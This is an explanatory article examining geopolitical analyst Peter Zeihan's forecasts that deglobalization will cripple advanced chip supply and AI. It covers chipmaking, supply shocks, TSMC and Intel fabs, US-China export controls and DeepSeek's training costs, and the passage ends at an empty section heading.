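# Peter Zeihan on AI, Chips and Data Centers

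## Who Peter Zeihan is and the theory behind his views on AI

Peter Zeihan (born 1973) is an American geopolitical analyst, author and speaker who forecasts how geography, population and trade will affect countries. He is best known for arguing that globalization is breaking down and that the United States will fare better than almost any other country as it does. His view of artificial intelligence follows from that older theory. He argues that AI in its present form cannot last because it runs on advanced computer chips that only a globalized economy can make.

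### Career and audience

Zeihan grew up in Marshalltown, Iowa, and studied political science at Truman State University and then Asian studies at the University of Otago in New Zealand. After working for the US State Department in Australia and at a Washington think tank, he joined Stratfor in 2000. Stratfor is a private Texas company that sells geopolitical analysis. He stayed for twelve years and became its vice president of analysis, as the publisher Little, Brown confirms. He also contributed to Stratfor's 2010 forecast for the coming decade, which predicted that China's economy would collapse within that period.

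In 2012 he founded his own consultancy, Zeihan on Geopolitics. According to the firm's *Meet Peter Zeihan*, its clients include energy companies, banks, farming interests, universities and the US military. His first solo book, *The Accidental Superpower* (2014), traced American power to geography: navigable rivers, two oceans and good farmland. He then wrote *The Absent Superpower* (2017), *Disunited Nations* (2020) and the bestseller *The End of the World Is Just the Beginning* (2022), which sets out his deglobalization theory in full. In the tenth-anniversary edition of *The Accidental Superpower*, Zeihan graded his old predictions and conceded, among other things, that he had overrated Russia's army.

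Most of his audience probably knows him from online video. He records short videos, often on a hiking trail, and answers questions from paying subscribers on Patreon, who also get the videos and newsletters early. In August 2026 Zeihan was still releasing podcast episodes of five or six minutes, and he also appears on much bigger shows, including Joe Rogan's. Hosts like him even when they doubt his predictions. Introducing him on The Prof G Pod in June 2025, Scott Galloway told listeners that Zeihan makes provocative predictions, "many of which are wrong."

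### The theory in four premises

In *The End of the World As We Know It* (2022), a podcast episode from the investment firm William Blair, Zeihan set out his whole theory, which rests on four premises.

1. American naval power made global trade safe. Before the Second World War, empires guarded their own shipping and fought over everyone else's, so trade was risky and markets were small. After the war, on Zeihan's account, the United States offered its allies a bargain: the Navy would patrol the oceans so that anyone could trade with anyone, and in return they would side with Washington against the Soviet Union. Safe shipping let countries specialize, down to single components, until an iPhone drew on about 1,100 parts and 10,000 supply-chain steps.

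Arnold Kling, an economist who reviewed the 2022 book for Econlib, accepts much of this but also credits the container ship and cheap energy for cheap transport. Noah Smith, another economist, doubts that keeping the sea lanes safe still requires Americans. In Noahpinion's *Book Review*, he points out that China's navy already has more ships than the US Navy and could crush piracy on its own, and that China would suffer terribly if the sea lanes closed.

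2. The United States is withdrawing that protection. In 2022 Zeihan's reasons were mostly political. The Soviet Union had gone, Americans were still paying for the patrols without getting much deference in return, and in seven or eight presidential elections running they had, he said, picked the more populist, anti-globalist candidate. He added a military reason. The Navy had built itself around aircraft carriers, which are good for attacking a country and poor for policing an ocean. Patrolling the world would take about 800 destroyers, by his count, and the Navy had 70.

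Smith objects that Zeihan never makes clear why America would simply leave, and that a coalition of the United States, Europe, India, Japan and others could take over the work. But Smith was writing while Joe Biden was arming Ukraine and shoring up alliances in Asia. In the summer of 2026, after a war with Iran had disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, Zeihan told The Jordan Harbinger Show that America was now retreating because it "had to", though he had always assumed it would want to. He said the war had used up half of America's Patriot interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles. His view changed less than he made it sound, since his argument about the number of destroyers was already about what the Navy could not do. Those events make an American retreat much easier to picture than it was in 2022, but they don't settle whether anyone else would fill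 the gap.

3. Most large economies are ageing, and so losing workers, consumers and capital. On a farm, children are free labor; in a city apartment they are an expense, and people have fewer of them. Seventy years of moving to cities have left many rich countries with a large generation entering retirement and a small one behind it. The effect on capital is the least obvious part. Retirees sell stocks and bonds and move into cash and short-term government debt, which leaves less money for long-term investment. Zeihan (2013), in *Geopolitical Analysis from Peter Zeihan*, was already arguing that ageing makes capital scarcer and dearer. It is also why he doubts that robots will rescue Japan, Germany or Italy: automation costs a lot to develop and install, and even more to update every time the product changes.

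Smith thinks Zeihan's argument is strongest here, though he also finds that the actual forecasts depend little on demographics. The claim about capital looks weaker than the one about workers, because Japan aged before any other country, yet its interest rates stayed near zero for most of a quarter-century.

4. Long supply chains therefore break, and North America suffers least. Zeihan expects the damage to feed on itself. Less trade means lower incomes and smaller markets, smaller markets support less specialization, and less specialization means less to trade. In a passage that Kling quotes, Zeihan claims that a 1 percent rise in the cost of one part is enough to wreck the economics of most existing supply chains. North America gets off lightly because it produces its own food and energy, and because the United States has a younger, cheaper workforce next door in Mexico. Zeihan acts on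 this himself. He told Galloway that he buys a spare iPhone at every new release, for the day the supply stops.

Smith answers that people adapt. Zeihan's book treats cobalt as indispensable to electric-car batteries, but carmakers have since been switching to cobalt-free batteries. World trade fell by half as a share of output in the 1930s, and war then disrupted shipping for years, yet living standards outside the war zones did not fall to 1870 levels. The reviewer in Angry Bear's *Book Review* (2025) gave up on the book partway through, complaining of "geography-demography determinism."

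Zeihan has since become less optimistic about North America. In June 2025 he still described American demography as the best there was, though he said the Trump administration's trade policy had damaged the wider outlook. A year later, on The Jordan Harbinger Show, he put the US birth rate at about 1.4 children per woman, near the bottom for rich countries, though the official figure for 2024 was closer to 1.6. He also said that spending on industrial construction had fallen for sixteen months in a row, and that AI data centers were about the only industrial facilities the country was still building. He still thinks North America is the best place to be, provided the United States ties itself more closely to Mexico and Canada.

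Smith expects "painful and complicated adjustment" where Zeihan expects collapse, and for most goods Smith's forecast seems more likely. His case is weaker for advanced chips, because carmakers had another battery chemistry to turn to, and it is much less clear what a chipmaker would use instead.

### How a high-end chip gets made

A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying, in the most advanced versions, tens of billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. The most important kind for AI is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which does many calculations in parallel. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the GPUs behind most of the leading AI models. Politics and Rights Review's *The AI Chip War* (2026) stresses that Nvidia depends on one company in Taiwan, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to manufacture them.

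Chipmaking begins with design, a long process that involves many people. In *Nvidia Purchases $5 Billion of Intel Stock*, a video from September 2025, Zeihan describes how a customer such as Google or Apple works out the architecture with a design firm, then takes it to the manufacturer, who reworks it. Hundreds of outside companies contribute parts and tests. The result is an instruction book several thousand pages long, which the factory follows exactly.

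In his video about the United Arab Emirates' chip ambitions, Zeihan describes the physical process of making chips, which starts with very pure silicon dioxide, an expensive sand. Manufacturers refine the sand into silicon, melt it, dip in a seed crystal and grow a single large crystal over days or weeks. Zeihan says the crystal weighs more than a car, but a few hundred kilograms is more typical. Manufacturers then slice it into thin discs called wafers and ship them to a fab, the factory that turns wafers into chips.

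The central step in the fab is lithography, or printing with light. Workers coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a machine shines light through a patterned plate called a photomask, or reflects light off it, onto the film. Chemicals wash away part of the film, and other machines etch the pattern into the layer beneath. The next step is doping, which adds small amounts of other elements to change how the silicon conducts. Then the wafer goes through heat treatment and returns for another layer. Zeihan says the cycle may repeat ten, twenty or ninety times.

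The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. The most advanced form of deep ultraviolet lithography (DUV), the older method, uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers (billionths of a meter). Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses light of 13.5 nanometers. Air and glass both absorb light at that wavelength, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the beam with mirrors. It makes the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines.

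Chipmakers can use DUV to print finer features than its wavelength suggests by printing one layer in several passes with slightly different masks. TSMC made its first 7-nanometer chips that way. But every extra pass takes time and adds a chance of error.

The "7-nanometer" in that sentence is the name of a node, a generation of chip manufacturing. Zeihan explains it as the size of the transistors. The number did once refer to a real dimension, but it no longer measures any one part of the chip. On a "3-nanometer" chip, for example, the transistor gates sit more than 40 nanometers apart. A smaller number still means that the maker can fit more transistors into the same area, usually with less power for each calculation.

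Zeihan's definition of a high-end chip varies. On The Jordan Harbinger Show, he said that AI uses chips of two, three and four nanometers, and that everything from one to seven needs EUV. In a 2025 video on AI in warfare, he set the AI threshold at three and smaller, and thought that a world without EUV would be stuck at "six or 7 or 8". In another video from around the same time, he said the world would lose the ability to make anything much more advanced than an iPhone 12, but that phone's main chip is a 5-nanometer part made with EUV. These differences matter less for today's leading AI chips, which could not be made under nearly all of these thresholds, than for which chips the world could still make, where they matter a good deal.

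A fab also needs a good yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If flaws land at random, the yield in a simple model is e^(−DA), where D is the number of flaws per square centimeter and A is the area of the chip. With one flaw for every ten square centimeters, a phone chip of one square centimeter has about a 90 percent chance of having no flaws, and a big AI chip of eight square centimeters has about a 45 percent chance. Makers salvage some of the flawed chips by switching off the damaged sections. Even so, a fab can have the right machines and print the right patterns for a node and still lose money on every wafer if its yield is too low.

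After the last layer, workers cut the wafer into individual chips, test them and package them, which means mounting each one in a housing that connects it to power and to other chips. Packaging has become demanding for AI because the GPU has to sit right beside stacks of very fast memory. The packaged parts go onto modules, the modules into servers and the servers into racks. Zeihan describes a data center as hundreds of racks in a room with really good cooling.

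Intel is an exception to this division of labor because it both designs chips and runs its own fabs. It is by far the largest American company that does so, but it has trailed TSMC at the newest nodes. In 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, and Nvidia then bought $5 billion of its stock, or roughly 4 percent. Zeihan was unimpressed by Nvidia's purchase, which many people saw as a rescue for American chipmaking. He argued that Nvidia's expertise was in design, while Intel lacked TSMC's manufacturing skill, ASML's machines and the many mid-sized suppliers around them, a lot of which are in Taiwan.

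### From chips to AI

Zeihan connects the two halves of his argument in a video made after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. He says the software is surprisingly small. He puts GPT-4 at about ten terabytes, which would fit on a few thumb drives held in one hand, and GPT-5 at two or three times that. If a model leaked, almost anyone could have a copy. But running it for millions of people takes enormous data centers full of processors, so he regards hardware as the real limit on AI. Those data centers need high-end chips, and he argues that making such chips depends on globalization, which he believes is ending.

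## Why he expects the supply of advanced chips to fail

In the same video, *The AI Race to Regression* (2025), Zeihan says a high-end chip takes about 9,000 companies, 30,000 pieces and 100,000 steps, spread around the world. The biggest cluster of companies is in the United States and the next biggest is around Taiwan, though he considers ASML, in the Netherlands, the most important single firm. Many of the steps are single points of failure, so if one stops, nothing can replace it in time and nobody gets any chips. He thinks losing almost any country to deglobalization would be enough to stop production, and he expects the decline to begin within a decade.

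By his estimate, the chips already in data centers would then wear out after three to six years. Governments and companies would compete for those that still worked. AI would shrink from something on everybody's phone to a tool for the few governments and companies that own data centers, and stay that way until someone rebuilt the whole supply chain.

### Counting the weak points

Zeihan cites the 9,000 companies in nearly every version of this argument, but his other figures vary. In his 2025 video on AI in warfare, he counted 30,000 steps for the whole chip. By August 2026, on The Jordan Harbinger Show, he counted 100,000 for the chip and 30,000 for ASML's EUV machine alone. In a video about Intel, he talked about having to replace 3,000 steps instead of 4,500.

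The total number of suppliers matters less than how many are irreplaceable. Zeihan's usual evidence is that about half of the companies make one product for one customer. But a company with only one customer may still be replaceable. A small German firm might sell a valve only to ASML, for example, while two rivals could make the same valve within months. In a video apparently from 2024, Zeihan does say that these small companies "have no competition globally", but he gives no evidence for it.

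Some rough arithmetic suggests that the 4,500 companies can't all be irreplaceable. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going out of action in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of a year without one would be 0.999^4500, or about 1 percent. High-end production would then have stopped almost every year. It hasn't, so either these companies are extraordinarily reliable or chipmakers can usually work around the ones that fail. Zeihan could fairly reply that a war or a collapse in trade would hit many of them at once. Some of the weak points he identifies are also real. ASML, the only seller of EUV machines, gets their mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss.

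### What past shocks did to chip output

Neon was an early test of his argument. It is used in the lasers of DUV machines, which chipmakers still need for many layers of chips made with EUV. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, supplied roughly half of the world's chip-grade neon, and both stopped work after Russia invaded in February 2022. Neon prices rose several-fold. Chipmakers drew on their stocks, recycled the gas and found other suppliers, and worldwide chip sales still reached a record of about $574 billion that year.

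Zeihan has also warned that if something happened in North Carolina, the world would lose the ability to purify silicon. In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, the North Carolina town that supplies most of the very pure quartz used in the crucibles where manufacturers melt silicon. Both quartz producers there shut down. The larger one, Sibelco, restarted in about two weeks, and no chip shortage followed.

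The Persian Gulf crisis of 2026 was a harder test. Fabs use helium to cool wafers, and Qatar produced nearly a third of the world's supply until 2 March, when it halted production after an Iranian attack on its gas plants. In April the blog Angry Bear reported that prices had soared and that some Asian chipmakers were slowing production. Analysts disagreed about how bad the disruption would get. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, called it "most likely a nothing burger" for chip sales, because the industry's supply managers had always reacted quickly. A follow-up, TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*, reported that TSMC recycles 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses. It also quoted GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, which expected to lose about half a percentage point of profit margin.

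Kara (2026) was much more worried. In *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility*, written on 9 June, Kara warned that the emergency stocks at East Asian fabs were almost gone and that chipmakers would have to ration helium within 90 days, or by early September. In October, TSMC was converting some 5-nanometer capacity to 3 nanometers and planning another Taiwanese fab because demand kept growing, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). TSMC would be unlikely to do that if it were short of helium, though smaller chipmakers may have had more trouble over the summer.

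The three shocks raised prices, caused a short delay and slowed some production, but never caused a total loss. That is strong evidence against the idea that any serious break in supply stops everything. It is weaker evidence about losing ASML or TSMC's main fabs, because neon, quartz and helium all had other sources, and most of world trade was still working when buyers looked for them.

### If production did stop

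How fast would AI shrink? Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Suppose that growth had gone on for years, then all production stopped, and every chip lasted exactly five years. At the moment of the stop, the share of all capacity ever sold that is more than x years old would be 2.5^(−x). Three years later, the chips that were already more than two years old would be dead, which is 2.5^(−2), or 16 percent. After four years the figure would be 40 percent, and after five years 100 percent. (About 1 percent had died before the stop. Leaving those chips out gives 15 and 39 percent.)

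Most chips are young because capacity has grown fast, so the decline would start slowly and end abruptly, with about 60 percent of capacity disappearing in the fifth year. Four years after the supply of new chips stopped, the world would still have about one and a half times the capacity it had a year before the stop.

In practice, chips wouldn't all fail at the same age, and many would probably outlast Zeihan's range. Data center owners often retire a working chip because a newer one does more computing with the same electricity. If no newer chips were available, owners would have good reason to keep the old ones running. Amin Vahdat, who oversees AI infrastructure at Google, said in 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still fully in use.

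In the 2024 video, Zeihan expected painful rationing even if the supply of chips did not stop completely. He thought the United States would probably have enough high-end chips for only one of four uses: crop genetics, worker productivity, finance or defense, and that choosing among them would be the most consequential decision facing the next president. No president has had to make that choice. Chips have been scarce, but largely because demand grew so fast. TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) described TSMC breaking with its usual practice to add capacity at a node that had already reached its target.

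His forecast for AI-specific chips was wrong when he made it. He described GPUs as gaming parts that happened to suit AI, and expected a purpose-built replacement, bigger than a dinner plate, to reach mass production only in 2029 or 2030. Google had been using Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), its own AI chips, since 2015 and renting them to customers since 2018. Cerebras, a Californian company, had unveiled a chip the size of a dinner plate in 2019. The mistake doesn't weaken his supply argument much, since TSMC makes those chips too.

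Zeihan's estimate of how long a rebuild would take keeps growing. In the 2024 video it was 10 to 15 years, which put the mass use of proper AI chips at about 2040. In 2025 it was 15 to 20 years and probably longer, so he called military AI a problem for the 2050s. By August 2026 it was 20 to 30 years. He said in the 2025 video that weapons needing any real decision-making would be "off the table". A year later he told Harbinger's listeners that Ukrainian drones were already choosing their own targets, using cheap chips of 15 or 28 nanometers or larger. He doesn't count those as AI drones, but they do what he had ruled out without needing high-end chips.

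### Taiwan as one weak point among thousands

Zeihan argues that a chip fab brings together products from thousands of other companies, and that losing enough of those companies would stop it even without a war. Many people see a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as the obvious threat to the chip supply. Zeihan accepts that Taiwan makes about 90 percent of high-end processors, but in *What Would a Conflict in Taiwan Look Like?* (2025) he said that he didn't really worry about Taiwan and that chips were still "absolutely not" safe. He usually worries most about Germany.

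A viewer asked why Taiwan would help move fabs to America if having the fabs guaranteed it American protection. Zeihan replied that they weren't much of a guarantee, because a war would also take suppliers elsewhere in East Asia offline, so American intervention couldn't save the chips. He also thought Taiwan was only pretending to move them. He said TSMC was stalling in Arizona and withholding blueprints, while its Japanese fabs ran ahead of schedule because Japan had asked only for older chips for cars.

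The first part of that answer overlooks that the fabs can protect Taiwan as long as leaders in Washington believe they are worth fighting for, whether or not the supply chain would survive the war. The second part is weaker now that TrendForce has reported that TSMC plans to make 3-nanometer chips in Arizona from the second half of 2027 and in Japan from 2028.

Zeihan thinks China's dependence on imported energy deters it from invading Taiwan. In *Is Now a Good Time for China to Invade Taiwan?*, from the spring of 2026, he granted that the Iran war had pulled American forces out of position and used up about half of their long-range munitions. But he said China imports about 80 percent of its crude oil, three-quarters of it from the Persian Gulf, where the US Navy already was. If China invaded, he said, Washington would cut off the oil, and famine would kill half of China's population within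 a year. He thought an invasion might work only if the United States decided not to intervene, which he couldn't rule out.

China does need foreign oil, and that may well make its leaders cautious. The famine is much harder to believe. The Gulf's share of China's oil imports is closer to half. In other videos Zeihan says that China imports 80 percent of its energy, but it produces about 80 percent at home, mostly from coal. The Gulf crisis was also a partial test of his forecast. In the spring he expected the effects by July to be "just catastrophic" for many countries. In August, after five months of lost Gulf oil, he told Harbinger he was surprised there had been no price shock.

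Taiwan is also vulnerable because it imports nearly all of its energy. The Deep Dive's *Taiwan Chips In Limbo* reported that the law required only 11 days' worth of natural gas in storage, with an increase to 14 planned. Gas generates close to half of the island's electricity, so a blockade could threaten the fabs within weeks, even if no troops landed.

### Bringing chipmaking to America

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to encourage companies to make chips in the United States. Zeihan objects that government efforts of this kind pay for fabs and ignore almost everything else, including design, materials, photomasks, testing and packaging. In *The AI Race to Regression*, he said he knew of nobody trying to bring the whole ecosystem under one roof, and he doubted it was possible.

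Zeihan is right that most of the money went to fabs, but the Commerce Department also made awards for purified silicon in Michigan, wafers in Texas and packaging in Arizona. In McKinsey's *Author Chris Miller on the global influence of semiconductors*, Miller, a historian of the chip industry, says policymakers broadly accept that self-sufficiency isn't viable outside a few niches, and that they want enough capacity at home to cope when something goes wrong.

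In *Where Would I Put a US Semiconductor Fab?*, Zeihan claims that the work after the fab takes more than ten times the labor and capital of the fab itself. Hundreds of companies share that work and must retool whenever the chips change. He thinks greater Phoenix, with about five million people, is too small to support that work. Texas has the industry but is running short of new workers. He prefers the Midwest, which has more than 40 million people, plenty of flat land, and blue-collar workers who are used to retraining mid-career.

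That is one reason he likes Intel's plan for a fab near Columbus, Ohio. Zeihan also argues that Intel handles more of the steps itself than TSMC does, which leaves it with perhaps a third fewer single points of failure. With its fabs already in the United States, Intel would have less to rebuild after a collapse, so he expects some version of it to matter more than TSMC in the long run. Intel has made progress in Arizona, where it put 18A, its most advanced node, into mass production in 2025, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. Zeihan once thought the Ohio fab would take two years at best, and more likely four, to produce its first wafers. But in February 2025 Intel moved the start of production there to 2030 or 2031, and that July it slowed construction again.

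TSMC's Arizona site has done much better than Zeihan expected. He admitted this around the end of 2024, in *TSMC's Semiconductor Production in the USA*, but said the site's 4-nanometer chips were probably not the kind to put in an AI server farm. Nvidia was using TSMC's 4-nanometer process for its H100 and newer Blackwell chips, which go into AI server farms, and in October 2025 it celebrated the first Blackwell wafer from Phoenix. Zeihan's remark also conflicts with his own statements, in November 2024 and August 2026, that AI chips include 4-nanometer ones. But he was right about packaging, because the Blackwell wafers still had to go to Taiwan for it.

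He said at the time that "God knows when" the site's later fabs would open. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) and *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026) now give dates for several of them.

| TSMC fab in Arizona | Latest reported position |
|---|---|
| First | Making 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024, and contributing to profits |
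| Second | Equipment due from the fourth quarter of 2026; 3-nanometer volume production planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Third | Equipment due in September 2027 |
| Fourth | Site preparation under way by July 2026 |
| Fifth | Construction began on 4 December 2026; no public production date |

TSMC's plan now totals $265 billion, and Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) reports that it includes advanced packaging on site, which would close the gap Zeihan pointed out. The fabs will still need ASML's machines and imported materials, so they protect the United States much better against losing Taiwan than against a general collapse in trade.

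Zeihan thinks American trade policy is undoing some of this progress. In *The Semiconductor Tariff Nightmare*, recorded on 15 January 2026, he attacked a new tariff on high-end chips that depended on how they would be used. He said an importer of 10,000 chips often doesn't know where they will end up, yet could face heavy penalties years later for declaring the wrong use. He predicted that the use of high-end chips would freeze, along with carmaking, aircraft manufacturing and heavy industry.

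The tariff was narrower than he made it sound. It put 25 percent on a small group of advanced AI chips and exempted those for American data centers, among other uses. He said himself that AI data centers were still going up in August, so the biggest users of high-end chips hadn't stopped investing. The sixteen-month fall in industrial construction he described began around April 2025, well before this tariff. His broader complaint is more convincing. When parts cross a border several times during production, a tariff on each crossing gives companies a reason to move the work out of the United States.

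## China, export controls and DeepSeek

American presidents have used both tariffs and export controls against China's technology industry. Export controls limit the sale of chips or chipmaking machines to certain countries or companies. In *TSMC Cuts China's Access to Advanced Chips*, a video from November 2024, Zeihan compared the two tools as Donald Trump prepared to take over from Joe Biden. He thought Trump's tariffs were sweeping but poorly enforced, so Chinese exporters could mislabel goods or send them through Vietnam. Biden's approach was more "surgical", with officials picking out sectors such as AI and trying to keep the technology from reaching China. This required willing allies and enough experts to follow thousands of supply-chain steps. Zeihan said neither approach was inherently correct and that a hybrid might be best.

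Trump and Biden differed less than that on chip controls. Gregory Allen, a former adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says in ChinaTalk's *Trump's Export Control Strategy* that Trump's first administration started the modern controls, including those on Dutch EUV machines. Biden then expanded them dramatically, according to the journal article *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025).

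Zeihan made the video because TSMC had just stopped taking Chinese orders for chips of seven nanometers or smaller. TechInsights had found a TSMC chip inside an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese technology company under US restrictions. Zeihan said TSMC acted before Washington told it to, but *The Chip Blockade Tightens* (Harrison, 2024) and GZERO Media both describe a US government order. More chips also reached Huawei than he suggested. In March 2025 Allen reported, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of these chips, which Huawei got through intermediaries.

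Zeihan considers the restriction on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines the most important export control. Without the machines, he said, China would be locked out of cutting-edge technology for years and could get high-end chips only by "hijacking shipments meant for someone else", probably not on the scale it needed. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that opposes blanket chip bans, agrees that restricting the machines works far better than restricting the chips. The restriction has held so far, though China is trying to build its own machines. Tech Policy Press' *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* describes China's EUV prototypes as a long shot. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a prototype in Shenzhen could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

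### Nvidia's sales to China

Trump loosened the limits on finished chips. In August 2025 he let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell some AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, which Fortune (2025) said turned export controls into "something like a bargaining chip". On 8 December he approved sales of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip. That same morning, as ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* points out, a US attorney had announced the interception of $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

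Beijing responded by blocking H200 imports, a decision Allen discusses in *The Future of Nvidia's H200 in China*. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* had already warned that keeping China dependent on American chips didn't fit with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. Zeihan similarly says in a 2026 video that China's leaders would rather have poor chips of their own than depend on anyone else's.

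Zeihan's comments on Nvidia have a mixed record. In January 2025 he predicted that the company would be in serious trouble if Trump decided it had played "fast and loose with sanctions". Instead, Trump let Nvidia sell better chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. In September 2025 Zeihan said Nvidia was "willing to bend the rules" on China. When he attacked the January 2026 chip tariff, he did not mention the H200, although Washington used the tariff to collect its 25 percent share of H200 sales to China.

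Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal on 12 November 2026. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) links the scandal to his pursuit of the Chinese market. *Chips, spies and a lame duck* (Kuo and Kuo, 2026) discusses allegations that restricted Nvidia chips reached China through Megaspeed, a Singapore company. The allegations are unproven, but they make Zeihan's suspicion of Nvidia look more reasonable.

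### DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. The Chinese firm DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at mathematics and coding, and investors had noticed that DeepSeek put its training cost at under $6 million. In a video made soon afterwards, Zeihan said the claimed cost was one-twentieth of the usual figure and called the claim "probably completely fabricated". But he also said it could be tested, because DeepSeek had published its methods and, if they worked, other people could reproduce them within weeks or months.

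The cost figure was real, but it covered only the GPU time used to train V3, the model underneath R1. In its report on V3, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The figure excluded earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek said, and the price of the chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that month that one of its comparable models had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which would make DeepSeek's saving well short of twentyfold.

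A rough calculation suggests that DeepSeek was honest about the computing time. Training takes about six calculations per parameter (a number the model adjusts as it learns) for each token (a word or part of a word). V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations. Over the 2.788 million GPU-hours DeepSeek reported, each chip would have averaged about 330 trillion calculations a second. That is a third of its rated speed at ordinary 16-bit precision, which is quite achievable.

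Zeihan said Nvidia had worked with DeepSeek to design a custom chip that complied with US sanctions. The chip was the H800, and ICLE explains that Nvidia created it for the whole Chinese market. Nvidia complied with the 2022 rules mainly by slowing the connections between chips. Zeihan said in the video that Biden had banned these chips a couple of months earlier, but the video's written introduction gives the correct date, late 2023. DeepSeek could keep using the H800s it already had.

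His account of the training was further off. He said DeepSeek had skipped teaching its model basic math and set it loose on calculus. Developers usually train a reasoning model in three stages: it learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, studies worked examples, and then practices on problems, with a reward for each right answer. DeepSeek skipped only the worked examples, and only in an experimental version called R1-Zero. Before it began practicing, that model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which included plenty of basic math. Practice alone raised its score on a hard American school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent. But its answers were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek used some worked examples to train R1 itself.

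Within days, a team at Berkeley reproduced the effect for about $30 in a small model that solved number puzzles. In March 2025 researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published an open training method that beat DeepSeek's result on a model of the same size with half the training steps. DeepSeek's own paper passed peer review and appeared in *Nature* that September. It reported that turning V3 into R1 cost a further $294,000. Nobody repeated the full V3 training run to check its reported cost, but the breakthrough was real by Zeihan's own test.

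Zeihan said that even if DeepSeek was telling the truth, China would be "utterly unable to participate" in its own breakthrough because it couldn't get or make the chips.

### Nine data centers for one

Zeihan developed that argument in *The AI Race: U.S. vs. China*, apparently from the summer of 2026. A viewer had asked whether looser ethics gave China an advantage. Zeihan thought not, since Silicon Valley was just as willing to take people's data, and said hardware would decide the race. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can make 7-nanometer chips with DUV. By Zeihan's estimate, these chips do a third as many computations as the best foreign chips and use two to three times as much power. He concluded that China would need nine data centers to match one in the United States.

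A chip that does a third of the computing at three times the power does one ninth as much computing per watt, so China would need nine data centers to match one that uses as much electricity as each of them. At twice the power, six would be enough. In either case, China would need only three times as many chips. Zeihan says a one-gigawatt data center holds about 500,000 GPUs, so the Chinese equivalent at three times the power would be 1.5 million GPUs spread over nine gigawatts.

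But Zeihan may have counted the same weakness twice. Just before giving these figures, he says that what matters is the number of computations per chip and the power "per computation". If the Chinese chips use three times as much power per computation, they are a third as efficient, and China needs three data centers.

Huawei's hardware supports the smaller number. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system with an Nvidia system of the same period. Huawei's system delivered about 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) from 384 chips and 559 kilowatts, while Nvidia's delivered about 180 from 72 chips and 145 kilowatts. Each Huawei chip did about a third as many calculations as an Nvidia chip, as Zeihan says, but it also drew less power. Per calculation, Huawei's system used about 2.3 times as much electricity. Nvidia's newer chips have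 probably widened the gap since then. Still, China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it can tolerate inefficient chips more easily than most countries.

Zeihan also says that fewer than 30 percent of SMIC's 7-nanometer chips work. A low yield makes working chips scarcer and more expensive, but it doesn't increase the electricity each one uses. If a wafer costs the same either way, a fab with a 30 percent yield makes a third as many working chips as it would with a 90 percent yield, and each one costs three times as much.

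His figure for yield looks a little low. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield on its latest AI chips had doubled in a year to about 40 percent, enough to make the production line profitable. He also claims that nobody else would accept a yield below 95 percent. That threshold is too high for big AI chips, because even a good fab produces many with flaws.

Zeihan says China has made only a few chips more advanced than 7 nanometers, with yields below 5 percent. In late 2025, TechInsights found that SMIC had made the main chip in Huawei's Mate 80 phone with a newer process, denser than SMIC's 7-nanometer process but still well behind TSMC's 5-nanometer process. A yield below 5 percent seems unlikely for a chip in a phone on general sale, though phone chips are much smaller and easier to make than AI chips.

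CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says American policymakers kept underestimating China's ability to work around export controls, most dramatically when Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer SMIC chip in 2023. Zeihan knew about that phone, yet in the DeepSeek video he said China's best GPU was about 14 nanometers and "a dozen generations behind". Huawei already had 7-nanometer AI processors, and TSMC went from 16 nanometers to 3 in four main generations.

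Zeihan's claims about quantity are better supported. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia was selling millions.

### Chinese models on worse chips

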